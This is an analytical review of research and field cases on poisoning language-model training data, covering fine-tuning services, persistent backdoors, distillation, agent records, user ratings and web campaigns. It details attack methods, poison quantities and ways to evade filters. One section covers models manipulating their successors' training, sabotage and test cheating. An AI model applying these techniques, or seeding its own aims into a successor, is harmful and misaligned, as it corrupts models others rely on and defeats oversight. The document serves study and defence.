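An easier option for suppliers is to alter a copy of a public dataset. Virtual prompt injection needed only 52 poisoned examples among 52,000 to slant many of a model's answers about Joe Biden. A person can write that many in an afternoon, so automation seems essential only for poison such as Phantom Transfer.

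#### Access

Automatic writing does nothing to get a hostile customer an account. At OpenAI the barrier is now close to absolute, since a newcomer can't start a fine-tuning job at all, however good the data. Elsewhere, the number of attempts may depend more on accounts than on datasets. Suppose that a provider catches a malicious job with probability $d$, closes the account the first time it does so, and has the same independent chance on every attempt. The expected number of jobs that get through before the account closes is

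$$\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

Suppose a provider closes a customer's account the first time it detects a poisoned dataset, and each attempt is independent. At the auditing agent's best detection rate of 56.2%, an attacker would get an average of about 0.8 poisoned datasets accepted before losing the account. Preparing a thousand datasets instead of ten barely helps, because the account will almost certainly be closed before the first ten are used. Real attempts aren't independent, since a dataset that has passed once will probably pass again, but the example shows why a provider gains more from closing the account than from only rejecting the file.

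A supplier of poisoned data has trouble getting people to use it. A language model can write a convincing description and plenty of good examples, but it can't as easily supply a reputation or a history of satisfied users. Machine-written data doesn't look suspicious in itself, because honest customers use it too. In late 2025, Microsoft launched a feature that generates synthetic training data for customers, so a provider that rejected all such data would also reject data made with the industry's own tools.

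#### Checks and use

Automation could help an attacker more with passing a provider's checks than with writing the poisoned examples, because a generator can revise its examples in response to a detector. AdvBDGen did this with its own classifiers. None of the studies described so far trains a generator against a provider's real checks, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Telling customers exactly why a job failed helps honest ones repair their data, but it also gives attackers information they can use to pass the checks.

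A poison generator makes little difference to the last step of an attack, using the poisoned model. If the attacker is a customer of a hosted service, the model stays on the provider's computers, where the provider can watch its output and switch it off. An attacker who supplies poisoned data to a deceived customer has even less control, and has to rely on a trigger that the customer's users will type themselves or on a behaviour that needs no trigger.

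### Whether automation changes the threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Making poisoned text easier to write changes the threat model only if it enables new people to attack or lets attackers do something new.

Automated generation of poisoned data changes very little for hostile customers who want a model without refusals. Such data already exists, and the harder parts are getting an account and passing the provider's checks. Automation could still let an attacker try many different attacks at once, and the provider has to stop them all while the attacker needs only one to succeed. *Jailbreak-Tuning* describes this imbalance. Trying many attacks may help somewhat against a provider that treats each fine-tuning job separately, but less against one that links jobs to accounts.

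The case for automation is stronger when the attacker deceives customers into using poisoned data. Automation lets one person produce large datasets on many subjects and create kinds of poison that nobody has shown how to write by hand. It also suits an attacker who doesn't care which company uses the data. However, the experiments start with the poisoned dataset already in the training run, so they don't measure how many customers would choose it over an established one.

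#### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it with no provider watching, so a common objection is that the commercial route matters little. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, fine-tuning open-weight models took 15 minutes on average on data-centre GPUs, compared with hours through the commercial services. Because a hostile customer who is content with an open model can avoid a provider's checks, closing or guarding a commercial service prevents only the extra harm that a more capable closed model could do. That extra harm may still be large, which is why *Jailbreak-Tuning* urges companies to show, before releasing a fine-tunable model, that it could not cause severe harm even with all its safeguards removed.

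Deceived customers aren't trying to avoid the provider's checks, and when they train an open model on their own computers, they lose whatever protection those checks gave them. Companies that leave OpenAI's service for open models may be in this position. They would have to screen the data themselves, and a small company may not think to do it.

#### Automated defence

Defenders can also automate. A provider could run Egler and colleagues' auditing agent on every fine-tuning job, but people would have to review its false alarms, which would probably cost more than the audits.

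A deceived customer who trains an open model could run the same kind of agent, because they too have the dataset and both versions of the model. But they would need to change its instructions so that it looks for favouritism as well as unsafe behaviour. A company also knows which subjects matter to its business, so it can ask the model about them before and after training, which an outside provider might not think to do.

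## Experiments on models that keep learning or learn from other models

An audit of a fine-tuning job compares a model before and after one round of training. Many models go through several rounds, and many learn from text that other models wrote. Poison can then enter at one point and take effect much later, sometimes in a model the attacker never had access to. Researchers have tested four routes:

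- In continual fine-tuning, which means repeated further training on new data after release, the backdoor is already in the released model.
- In training on another model's output, the poison comes from the teacher.
- In training on records of agents at work, the poison can be in the records, in the starting model, or on a website that an agent visited.
- In training on user feedback, the poison comes from the ratings.

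### Repeated fine-tuning after release

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives when users keep training a model they have downloaded. They attacked three small open models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to judge whether a text was positive or negative. After release, the user trained the model twice on clean data, first on the same sentiment task and then on mathematics and programming problems. The attacker acted only once, before release, and did not know what the user would do.

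An ordinary trigger made of rare tokens mostly stopped working after the clean sentiment training. In the two larger models, its success rate fell from 46% and 87% at release to 0% and 4%. The success rate of a trigger optimised to implant the backdoor as strongly as possible fell from 100% in all three models to between 15% and 29%.

The researchers' own attack, P-Trojan, still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds. It uses a search program to find a trigger for which clean training also reinforces the backdoor. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean task's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let $g_b$ be the gradient of the backdoor's loss. A small clean training step of size $\eta$ moves the model along $-g_c$, which changes the backdoor's loss by about

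$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_b^\top g_c=-\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, learning the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. The search raised the cosine from 0.20 for an ordinary trigger to 0.60.

This explanation is incomplete. The ordinary trigger's cosine was also positive, so by the same argument clean training should have strengthened that backdoor. Instead, its success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the smallest model. The formula holds only for small steps, and the researchers measured the gradients at the model's last layer rather than over all its weights.

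#### Methods that prevent forgetting

A model trained on new tasks tends to lose its old skills. Users can prevent this by mixing in examples of the old task, which is called replay, or by freezing some of the weights. Both methods also preserved the backdoor. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model after both rounds of clean training.

| Method in the second round | Backdoor success | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematics | Programming |
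|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, new tasks only | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The headline figure of 99% to 100% therefore depends on replay. Without it, the backdoor lost a third of its effect in the one model tested. Replay probably helped because the old examples came from the task that the trigger was designed to match. Replaying examples from another task might not protect the backdoor as well, but the study did not test this.

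P-Trojan may also be easier to notice than the abstract suggests. With replay, the poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of the math problems, while a model that never had a backdoor solved 58.9%. A detector that monitors a model's internal activity flagged 99% of requests containing the trigger, but also 10% of clean requests.

The attack requires control over the original training, so the result does not apply to someone who only slips examples into someone else's dataset. The result is also not evidence about language models as poison generators, because a search program chose the trigger and no language model wrote the examples.

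### Training on another model's output

Developers often have one model answer a large set of questions and train another on the answers. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked whether poison in the first model reaches the second. They poisoned 2% of the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then had it answer ordinary questions and counted how many answers contained the poison.

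Very few did. The study puts the share at under 0.1%, although its detailed results include higher values, up to 0.45% for backdoors and 1.1% for a false mathematical fact. The main reason is that ordinary questions seldom touch on the poisoned subject. If a share $q$ of the questions do, and the poison works on a share $a$ of those, the poisoned share of the new dataset is about

$$r=q\,a.$$

In a sample of more than four million questions from public datasets, $q$ was at most 0.24% for the subjects tested. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, adding more poison to the first model can't raise $r$ above $q$. The mathematical fact was probably an exception because it can appear in solutions to problems that don't ask about it.

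Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists ordinary poison. This is right for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because ordinary questions will almost never contain the trigger. It is less certain for poison that slants answers on a common topic, because the effect of some poison depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. If 0.1% of examples are poisoned, a set of 5,000 contains only five, but a set of 52,000 contains 52, which was enough for virtual prompt injection.

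#### Poison designed to spread

The Virus Infection Attack places the poisoned statement inside ordinary answers to other questions. The model then learns to produce the statement whatever the user asks, so the attacker no longer depends on $q$. One version puts the statement in quotation marks, and another uses a language model to write text that links it to the rest of the answer. The table shows how much of the synthetic data contained the statement, starting from the same 2% in the original training set.

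| Planted statement | Ordinary poison | In quotation marks | With machine-written linking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a politician | 0–0.2% | 57.9% | 23.0% |
| False mathematical fact | 0.2–1.1% | 57.5% | 14.5% |
| Praise for a company | under 0.1% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

The poison became 7 to 29 times as common as it had been in the original data. The researchers also passed both kinds of poison through five generations of models, each trained on the previous one's answers to clean questions. Ordinary poison weakened sharply after the first generation, while poison designed to spread remained stable or grew stronger.

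The language model's linking text made the poison harder to detect. A filter that looks for abrupt changes in how predictable the text is caught 33% of poisoned examples with the linking text and 49% without it, while wrongly flagging 13.6% of clean examples. But for two of the three statements, the linking text also made the poison spread much less.

Spreading also makes the poison easier to notice. A model that inserts the same opinion into a quarter or more of its answers, on any subject, would soon puzzle its users. A developer could also find the poison by searching the synthetic data for claims that recur in unrelated answers, though the study did not test this defence. The attack is a greater threat to developers who train on millions of unexamined answers than to those who make even simple checks.

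### Wrong answers as a defence against copying

Competitors can train a cheap copy of a commercial model on its answers, and the owner could try to spoil the copy by poisoning the output with some wrong answers. Jiang (2026) tested this in *DistillGuard*, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student. The teacher wrote the wrong answers, which were meant to look plausible. The student trained on 10,000 answers about mathematics, programming and general topics.

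The defence affects honest customers too, because the owner can't tell them from copiers. In the table, the customers' scores are the teacher's normal scores reduced by the published percentage losses. The conversation score is out of ten.

| Wrong answers | Mathematics, customers | Mathematics, copied model | Conversation, customers | Conversation, copied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% | 8.44 | 8.20 |
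| 5% | 75.4% | 66.6% | 8.34 | 7.84 |
| 15% | 68.4% | 65.6% | 8.30 | 7.75 |
| 30% | 60.0% | 66.6% | 8.05 | 7.63 |

If 30% of answers were wrong, a paying customer would get correct mathematics answers less often than the copier's model would produce them. The defence did somewhat better in conversation, where scores fell more for the copy than for customers. Programming scores hardly changed for either.

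The wrong answers probably did little damage because each was wrong in its own way, so they did not reinforce one another as a backdoor's repeated examples do, and the correct answers outweighed them. Alternatively, the student may already have known the mathematics. Jiang started from a model that could follow instructions and solve problems, and the main results do not include its score before copying. If it already scored about 67%, the experiment shows that wrong answers did not destroy an existing skill, but not whether they could prevent the student from learning a new one.

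Jiang tested only one pair of related models, and the copier used every answer without checking it. A more careful copier could check the mathematics with a solver, run the programs and discard whatever failed, which would weaken the defence further. Customers can't easily do the same, since someone who could verify every answer would have less need to buy the answers.

### Records of agents at work

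Agents learn partly from records of what earlier agents saw and did at each step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three points at which an attacker could interfere. The attacker can supply poisoned records, release a starting model that already has a backdoor, or control a web page or tool that a teacher agent uses while a developer records it. In the last case, text planted on the page gets the teacher to do something harmful, and the record of that action becomes training data for a smaller student without the attacker ever touching the dataset.

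The backdoor made an agent send a user's private information to the attacker when a certain cue appeared. The researchers tested it on customer-service and browsing tasks, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold. In the customer-service tasks, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 gave the attack a success rate of 1%, but 100 raised it to 97%. With 200 poisoned records, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on models with 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so a developer who monitored only task performance would not detect the poisoning.

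After training on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and every time on browsing tasks. Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised the share of tasks completed from 35.4% to 45.3% but left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. The cue never appeared in these tasks and the reward depended only on finishing them, so nothing in this training discouraged the harmful action.

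These results seem to conflict with those of Cui and colleagues, whose ordinary backdoor largely disappeared. The poison rate may explain the difference, because Boisvert and colleagues tested persistence on models whose earlier training data was 25% or 50% poisoned. The type of trigger may also matter. In the browsing experiments, at a poison rate of 5%, a trigger made of meaningful text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random characters of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Models that learn a meaningless trigger less readily may also forget it more easily, though neither study tested this directly.

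#### Poison from a website

When the attacker controlled part of the environment, 200 poisoned records entered the customer-service data and 1,242 entered the browsing data. The student agents later leaked information in 100% of the customer-service tests and 91.7% of the browsing tests. The poisoned browsing records had first passed two rounds of checks in which language models labelled them and judged their quality.

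The cue in these tests was the same planted text that the teacher had followed, so part of the effect is ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues measured this part by testing the student before it was trained on the poisoned records. It followed the planted text 17% of the time in the customer-service tasks and 41% in the browsing tasks. Training then made it much more susceptible. A student trained on clean records would have been a better comparison, because learning to use tools could itself make a model more likely to follow instructions on a page.

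Four models built to detect harmful content missed most of the poisoned records, except that one of them caught 69.3% of those in the browsing data with no false alarms. That would have left about 380 poisoned records. Direct poisoning began to have some effect at 225 records and became reliable somewhere between 225 and 454, so it is unclear whether 380 would have been enough for a reliable attack. The researchers consider it more than enough, based on the 225 figure. A filter of this quality might have weakened the attack considerably, and a developer could also remove every record from any site where the filter flagged something.

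Automated collection of training examples matters more in this attack than automated writing. A person who recorded each task by hand would probably notice an agent sending a customer's details to an unknown address, but developers use teacher agents so that nobody has to watch each task. The attacker needs to write only one piece of planted text, and the developer's own teacher agent then generates the poisoned examples.

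### Ratings from users

A user who rates answers has less control than the other attackers, because the victim model writes the text. The user can only prompt the model to make a false answer likely and then reward that answer when it appears. Hillel and colleagues measured how much this restriction hinders the attacker. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned with a claim about an imaginary animal.

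When the attacker could write the training examples directly, the model gave false answers to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open-ended ones. When the attacker could only prompt and rate, the rate of false multiple-choice answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. The open-ended answers did not change, even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. Attacking through prompts and ratings is therefore much less effective in ordinary conversation than the multiple-choice results suggest.

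Poisoned ratings worked better when they encouraged something the model could already do. After 200 of them, the model wrote code with a certain security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than replacing a fact.

Ratings from honest users did little to weaken the attack, at least on multiple-choice questions. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose a false piece of financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned ratings. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as in many of the backdoor experiments. The researchers mixed the honest and poisoned ratings in one training run, so the result doesn't show whether a later round of honest ratings would undo the effect.

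The training method made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The study describes these results as comparable to KTO's, but the effect on multiple-choice questions was several times weaker with DPO.

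One person could enter 200 ratings in a day. False claims in open-ended answers seem to require thousands, so a program would be more useful there. But the provider can limit how many ratings it uses from each account, and the attacker may then need more accounts rather than more text, as with fine-tuning services.

### A generator that shapes its successor

In all these experiments, a person chooses what the poison should do. Developers also use existing models to write, select and check training data for new ones, so a model with its own aims might try to pass them on. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) calls this successor system manipulation. Its definition covers poisoning a successor's training data, giving a false assessment of the successor's safety, carrying the current model's goals over to it, and trying to replace it with a copy of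 the current model.

A model can pass a tendency to its successor through training data only if it has that tendency, puts it into the data without being instructed to, and the data changes the successor. The best evidence is for the last condition. Subliminal learning shows that a teacher's data can change a student in this way even if the teacher has no plan to do so.

Evidence for the other two conditions comes mainly from written scenarios. Kumarage and colleagues gave 11 open-weight models 1,052 scenarios, 147 of them about successors. A language model checked each response, and the reasoning before it, for a list of warning signs, and flagged between 14.5% and 72.7% of cases, depending on the model tested. These rates cover seven kinds of risk, including flattery and cheating on tests, so they don't measure how often models would manipulate a successor.

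Such responses are hard to interpret. In one scenario, a model at a drug company must help prepare its replacement, which is more accurate overall but misses some rare signs of toxicity. Advice to delay the replacement until after a regulatory deadline counts as sabotage on the checklist, because the delay keeps the old model in use, but a careful human engineer might give the same advice for safety reasons. A more specific sign, on the checklist for the model's reasoning, is that the model considers putting its own decision rules into the replacement's training data.

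Even that sign would only be evidence of what a model writes in an imagined situation. No successor was trained on the results. Newer models also had much lower rates than older ones from the same developers, and the researchers can't tell whether the newer models behave better or more often recognise that they are being tested.

A developer can guard against part of this risk without knowing whether a model has aims. If an older model wrote much of the training data, the developer can test the new model for the older one's known traits, whether those were passed on by accident or design. Having an unrelated model or a person check the data also helps, because if the same model writes and approves the data, any bias it has could affect both steps.

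### Whether repeated training gives an attacker feedback

An attacker gets little feedback from a single training run, but repeated training could provide more. The attacker can test each new version of a public model to see what the previous poison did, and the developer pays for the training.

The benefit depends on how much of the result the attacker can see. P-Trojan's attacker sees none of it, because users train their copies of the model in private. Someone who poisons a teacher model can check the students only if they are public and the attacker knows which models they are. An attacker with a website gets feedback sooner, because visiting agents send any information they leak to the attacker's own server. The attacker can then tell that an agent obeyed the planted text, but not whether a record of its visit entered anyone's training data.

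Attackers who rate answers as users can best see whether their attack worked, because they can question each new version about the claim they tried to plant. They can then change their prompts and ratings. A language model could run this cycle on its own, but it would learn slowly. If the developer updates the target model every month, the attacker gets 12 results a year, compared with the tens of thousands of scored attempts in Tava's experiments on prompt attacks. The results are also noisy, as the repeated runs in *SilentCall* showed, so a single release is weak evidence of whether the attacker's latest change helped.

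Repetition could help an attacker in a simpler way, by letting poison accumulate. Suppose the attacker gets $m$ poisoned ratings into each round, the developer keeps the old ratings in the training data, and the attack needs $M$ of them in total. It then succeeds after about

$$T=\frac{M}{m}$$

rounds. At 20 ratings a round, an attacker would reach 100 after five rounds, with no feedback at all. If the developer trains only on new ratings, the answer depends on how much of the earlier effect survives each round, which the experiments on user ratings did not measure.

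Repeated training also gives defenders more information. A developer can ask successive versions of a model the same questions, notice when an answer changes, and trace the change to the ratings behind it. An attacker who keeps trying leaves more evidence each time, and the developer can go back to an earlier version.

None of these studies tests an attacker who observes one round of training and revises the poison for the next. The Virus Infection Attack comes closest to a repeated process, but its attacker plants the poison once and lets it spread. A direct test would compare two attackers over several rounds of training, each adding the same number of examples. One would see every new version of the model before writing the next batch, and the other would write all its batches in advance. The difference between their success rates would show how much the feedback helps.

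## Poisoning observed outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what poison went into which model. Outside the laboratory, people usually see only one end of the process, either false text on the web or a strange answer from a chatbot. To judge such a case, a reader needs to know whether a language model wrote the text, whether the text entered training data or a chatbot only retrieved it from the web, whether anyone measured an effect on a model, and who is making the claim.

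### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that offers faulty text and code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Sympathetic website owners link to it or set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it. It became widely known in January 2026, when Futurism quoted its makers as calling machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and saying they wanted to damage it. One of them told another news site, The Register, that the group's members work for major US AI companies, but they are anonymous, so outsiders can't check this.

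Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Almost all were unique, because the service generates a new response for every request. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. Typical defects were broken logic, misused programming functions and invented facts. The sample included no ordinary code for comparison, and ordinary code also contains defects. About a third of the sampled output had no defect and would therefore serve as ordinary training data.

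Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of its generator between February and June 2026, but it is unclear whether a language model writes the material. One sample, a fluent baseball report, names a team that doesn't exist. A language model could have written it, but so could a simple program that replaces names in real articles.

According to an April 2026 blog post on bubbles.town, the campaign aims to serve one terabyte of poison a day by the end of the year. At about four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, nearly as much as the largest training set in the experiments behind the 250-document result. This target covers what the service sends out, not what anyone keeps. Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from the service in the six monthly Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers fetch or store,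 so those crawlers may have collected far more, or nothing.

Collected text still has to pass a developer's filters. When the researchers ran the faulty code through the published filters of StarCoder2, an open coding model, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. But StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories rather than web pages, so this result matters only if someone uploads the faulty code to a repository. Three sets of web filters passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the faulty text. They mostly rejected it because it was formatted like technical documentation, not because it was wrong.

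Asking a language model to find the errors didn't work well either. Six models' agreement with the human annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that only some types of poison survive this step.

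Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so they did not measure its effect. Serious harm is unlikely at the volume they found, because 14 documents are a negligible share of a web crawl. Poison Fountain's errors also differ from page to page, so they don't reinforce one another as a backdoor's examples do.

Crawler tarpits, an older and different kind of tool, have got further into training data. They trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste the crawlers' time. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, fills its pages with nonsense from a simple statistical program that chains words together. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one page from a Nepenthes maze. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl copy to the second. A single page would hardly affect a model, but it shows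 that deliberately generated nonsense can get into a released training set. Poison Fountain could not have appeared in the search because the version of FineWeb they used ends in June 2025.

### The DeepSeek R1 episode

Banerjee and Aarne describe a case in which planted text reportedly changed a model itself. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories and that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, after which users could get past the model's safeguards. Pliny acted alone, and they do not describe a language model writing any of the text.

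Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny poisoned the model and call the backdoor successful, but their only cited source is a post that Pliny co-wrote. The claim is plausible, since small amounts of poison were enough in several experiments, but one self-report can't establish it.

A convincing demonstration that planted text had poisoned DeepSeek's R1 would have to rule out other explanations. DeepSeek has not released R1's training data, so outsiders can't look for the text there, but they can download the model's weights and run it offline. If the planted cue still worked, the model could not be looking the text up. Testers would also need to compare R1 with a model trained before the text appeared, because a prompt that gets past R1's safeguards might work just as well on a model that never saw the text. Even then, R1 might have learned the cue from other websites that quoted it.

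### Why fast effects point to retrieval

In February 2026, the technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The article's effect is unusually clear because no true source could have supplied that answer. Germain didn't need a language model to write the text.

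*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account as an example of poisoned training data, but the timing suggests that the chatbots retrieved the article rather than trained on it. Developers take much longer than a day to collect new data, train a model on it and release the result. Some chatbots had also said that the article might be a joke, and after Germain added a statement that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while. An edit can affect a chatbot's answers that quickly only if the chatbot looks the page up.

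In an even faster example, a reader asked Grok, another chatbot, about the contest and pasted its answer in a comment under Schneier's post less than four hours after the post appeared. Grok called the article deliberately fake and listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered it.

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post invented news, hoping that AI systems will repeat it. One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after being bitten by Vice President JD Vance, whose age it gave as 205. DuckDuckGo's AI search results then showed users the false claims that Trump had died of rabies on that date and that Vance, who had infected him, had also died of it.

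Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the error on June 25, 18 days after the supposed death. He blamed both the coordinated posts and the AI's poor handling of its sources. The error much more likely came from posts that DuckDuckGo's AI search tool found in a search than from training. The tool uses models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and for training to be the cause, one of those companies would have had to train on the hoax and release the new model within 18 days.

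The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Reddit told the magazine that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, called such attacks "pretty effective", but the article's only example is the rabies answer, which DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected since. The article does not report whether members use language models to write their posts. The same month, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement that hopes to make future models less reliable, which would be a much bigger achievement than fooling a search tool for a few days.

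If a model repeats a false claim very soon after it is published, the timing can rule out training as the source. A delay of weeks doesn't rule out retrieval, because a search engine may also take that long to find a page. A better test is to ask the model the same question with web search switched off. If the false answer disappears, it came from retrieval.

### Articles written for chatbots to find

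Companies have a commercial reason to influence chatbots' answers. Marketers call the practice generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with the older business of raising websites in search results. Ford told AdNews that the same activity may count as poisoning or as a brand campaign, depending on who describes it.

*AI被投毒产业链揭秘* (购机向导录, 2026), a self-published column on the Chinese portal Sina, describes a trade in which operators use AI tools to write false reviews in bulk and post them on platforms that chatbots often cite. When a chatbot repeats the claims, people share screenshots of its answer as if they were proof. The column's main example is the Huawei Mate 90. One account had published more than 100 supposed reviews of it over several months, although the phone was not yet on sale.

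The column takes this example from a technology blogger and does not measure how many chatbot answers changed. One person could write a hundred articles by hand over several months, so the number alone doesn't show that a machine wrote them. The column mostly describes retrieval, although it claims, without evidence, that false articles also get into training data.

On August 15, the day the column appeared, China's state security authorities warned that AI poisoning was a threat to commerce and national security. According to the column, China's rules on generative AI require providers to use lawful and reliable training data but don't specifically cover people who pollute it. One social media user had published a legal warning letter that gave platforms and AI companies 48 hours to remove false claims. Removing the claims would help keep AI systems from retrieving them, but it wouldn't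 help with models already trained on them.

#### A government-funded think tank

Governments also have an interest in chatbots' answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026) describes a website that posed as a US think tank and published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. Seventy-three appeared within two days, and none named an author. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the foreign-policy think tank Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created the site. The Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

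Given that speed, a language model almost certainly wrote most of the text, though the article does not say so. The campaign was still expensive. If the payment covered only the site, it came to nearly two dollars a word. It may have covered other work too, and the text was probably the least expensive part.

Whether such a campaign changes models or only what they retrieve is still in dispute. Columbia Journalism Review takes the stronger view, that published material becomes part of a model's training data and loses its source there. It offers no measurement for this case. Figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much would get through. FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of a raw sample of web pages, of which only 28.1% were in English. The filters are meant to keep only English text, so the share of English pages that survived was about

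$$\frac{0.087}{0.281}\approx 0.31.$$

If a crawler collected all hundred reports and they were kept at the same rate as the average English page, about 31 would remain, totaling some 155,000 words. Fluent reports might be kept more often, and near-copies would be kept less often.

The effect of those words would depend on what else the training data contained about the same subject. Millions of other pages discuss Israel, so 31 reports would probably have little effect on a model's general answers about the country. They could have more effect on a narrow question that hardly anyone else has written about. The same is true of retrieval, where the hot-dog article worked partly because no other pages competed with it. A proper test would compare answers from models trained before and after the campaign, with web search switched off. Without that test, the case shows that someone tried to influence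 chatbots, but not that they poisoned a model.

### The limits of field evidence

The table compares the six main cases. In the two with a clear effect, the false text almost certainly reached the chatbot through retrieval.

| Case | Written by a language model? | Training or retrieval? | Effect on answers | Main source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Unclear | Found in a public web archive; use in training unknown | None measured | Its makers and Zhang and colleagues |
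| DeepSeek R1 | Apparently not | Training, according to the claim | Claimed, with no independent test cited | The person who planted the text |
| Hot-dog contest | No | Retrieval | Several chatbots repeated it | The journalist who invented it |
| Trump and rabies | Not reported | Almost certainly retrieval | One search tool repeated it | Journalists |
| Mate 90 reviews | Yes, according to the claim | Mainly retrieval | Not measured | Bloggers |
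| Fake think tank | Very likely | Unknown | Not measured | A researcher and journalists |

These cases are a poor sample of all poisoning. Most became public because someone announced them or because the result was absurd. A carefully hidden backdoor would attract no such attention, so the lack of confirmed cases says little about how many there are. Suppose each hidden attack has an independent chance $d$ of becoming public. The chance that $n$ attacks all stay hidden is $(1-d)^n$, which remains above 5% as long as

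$$n<\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)}\approx\frac{3}{d}.$$

If one attack in a hundred is discovered, observing no attacks is compatible with almost 300 having occurred. Nobody knows the real discovery rate $d$, and the true number of attacks could also be zero.

AI developers could fill part of this gap, but they rarely publish incidents of poisoned data. They have some good reason not to, since describing what a filter caught may help the next attacker, but their secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on public archives such as Common Crawl. Searching these archives for known text is little use for finding Poison Fountain's output, because the service rarely sends the same page twice. Zhang and colleagues had to look for records of visits to its address instead. This method would miss anyone who served such text from an undisclosed address.

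Campaigners have reason to exaggerate. In Poison Fountain's Reddit group, 39.5% of discussions contained a claim that the poison works, and 16.3% contained some scepticism. The developer wrote more than half of the posts. Companies that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) also profit when customers believe it works, and security researchers gain attention from a dramatic success. Failures get less publicity because a false article is less newsworthy when no chatbot repeats it.

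Publicity can also spoil later tests. If a future model knows about the hot-dog championship with web search switched off, it may have learned that from news reports about the hoax. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by publishing harmless invented facts on known dates, telling nobody, and waiting for new models. They could vary how many pages carried each fact and whether a person or a language model wrote the pages, then question the models offline. They could also ask about invented facts they had never published, to measure how often a model guesses the expected answer.
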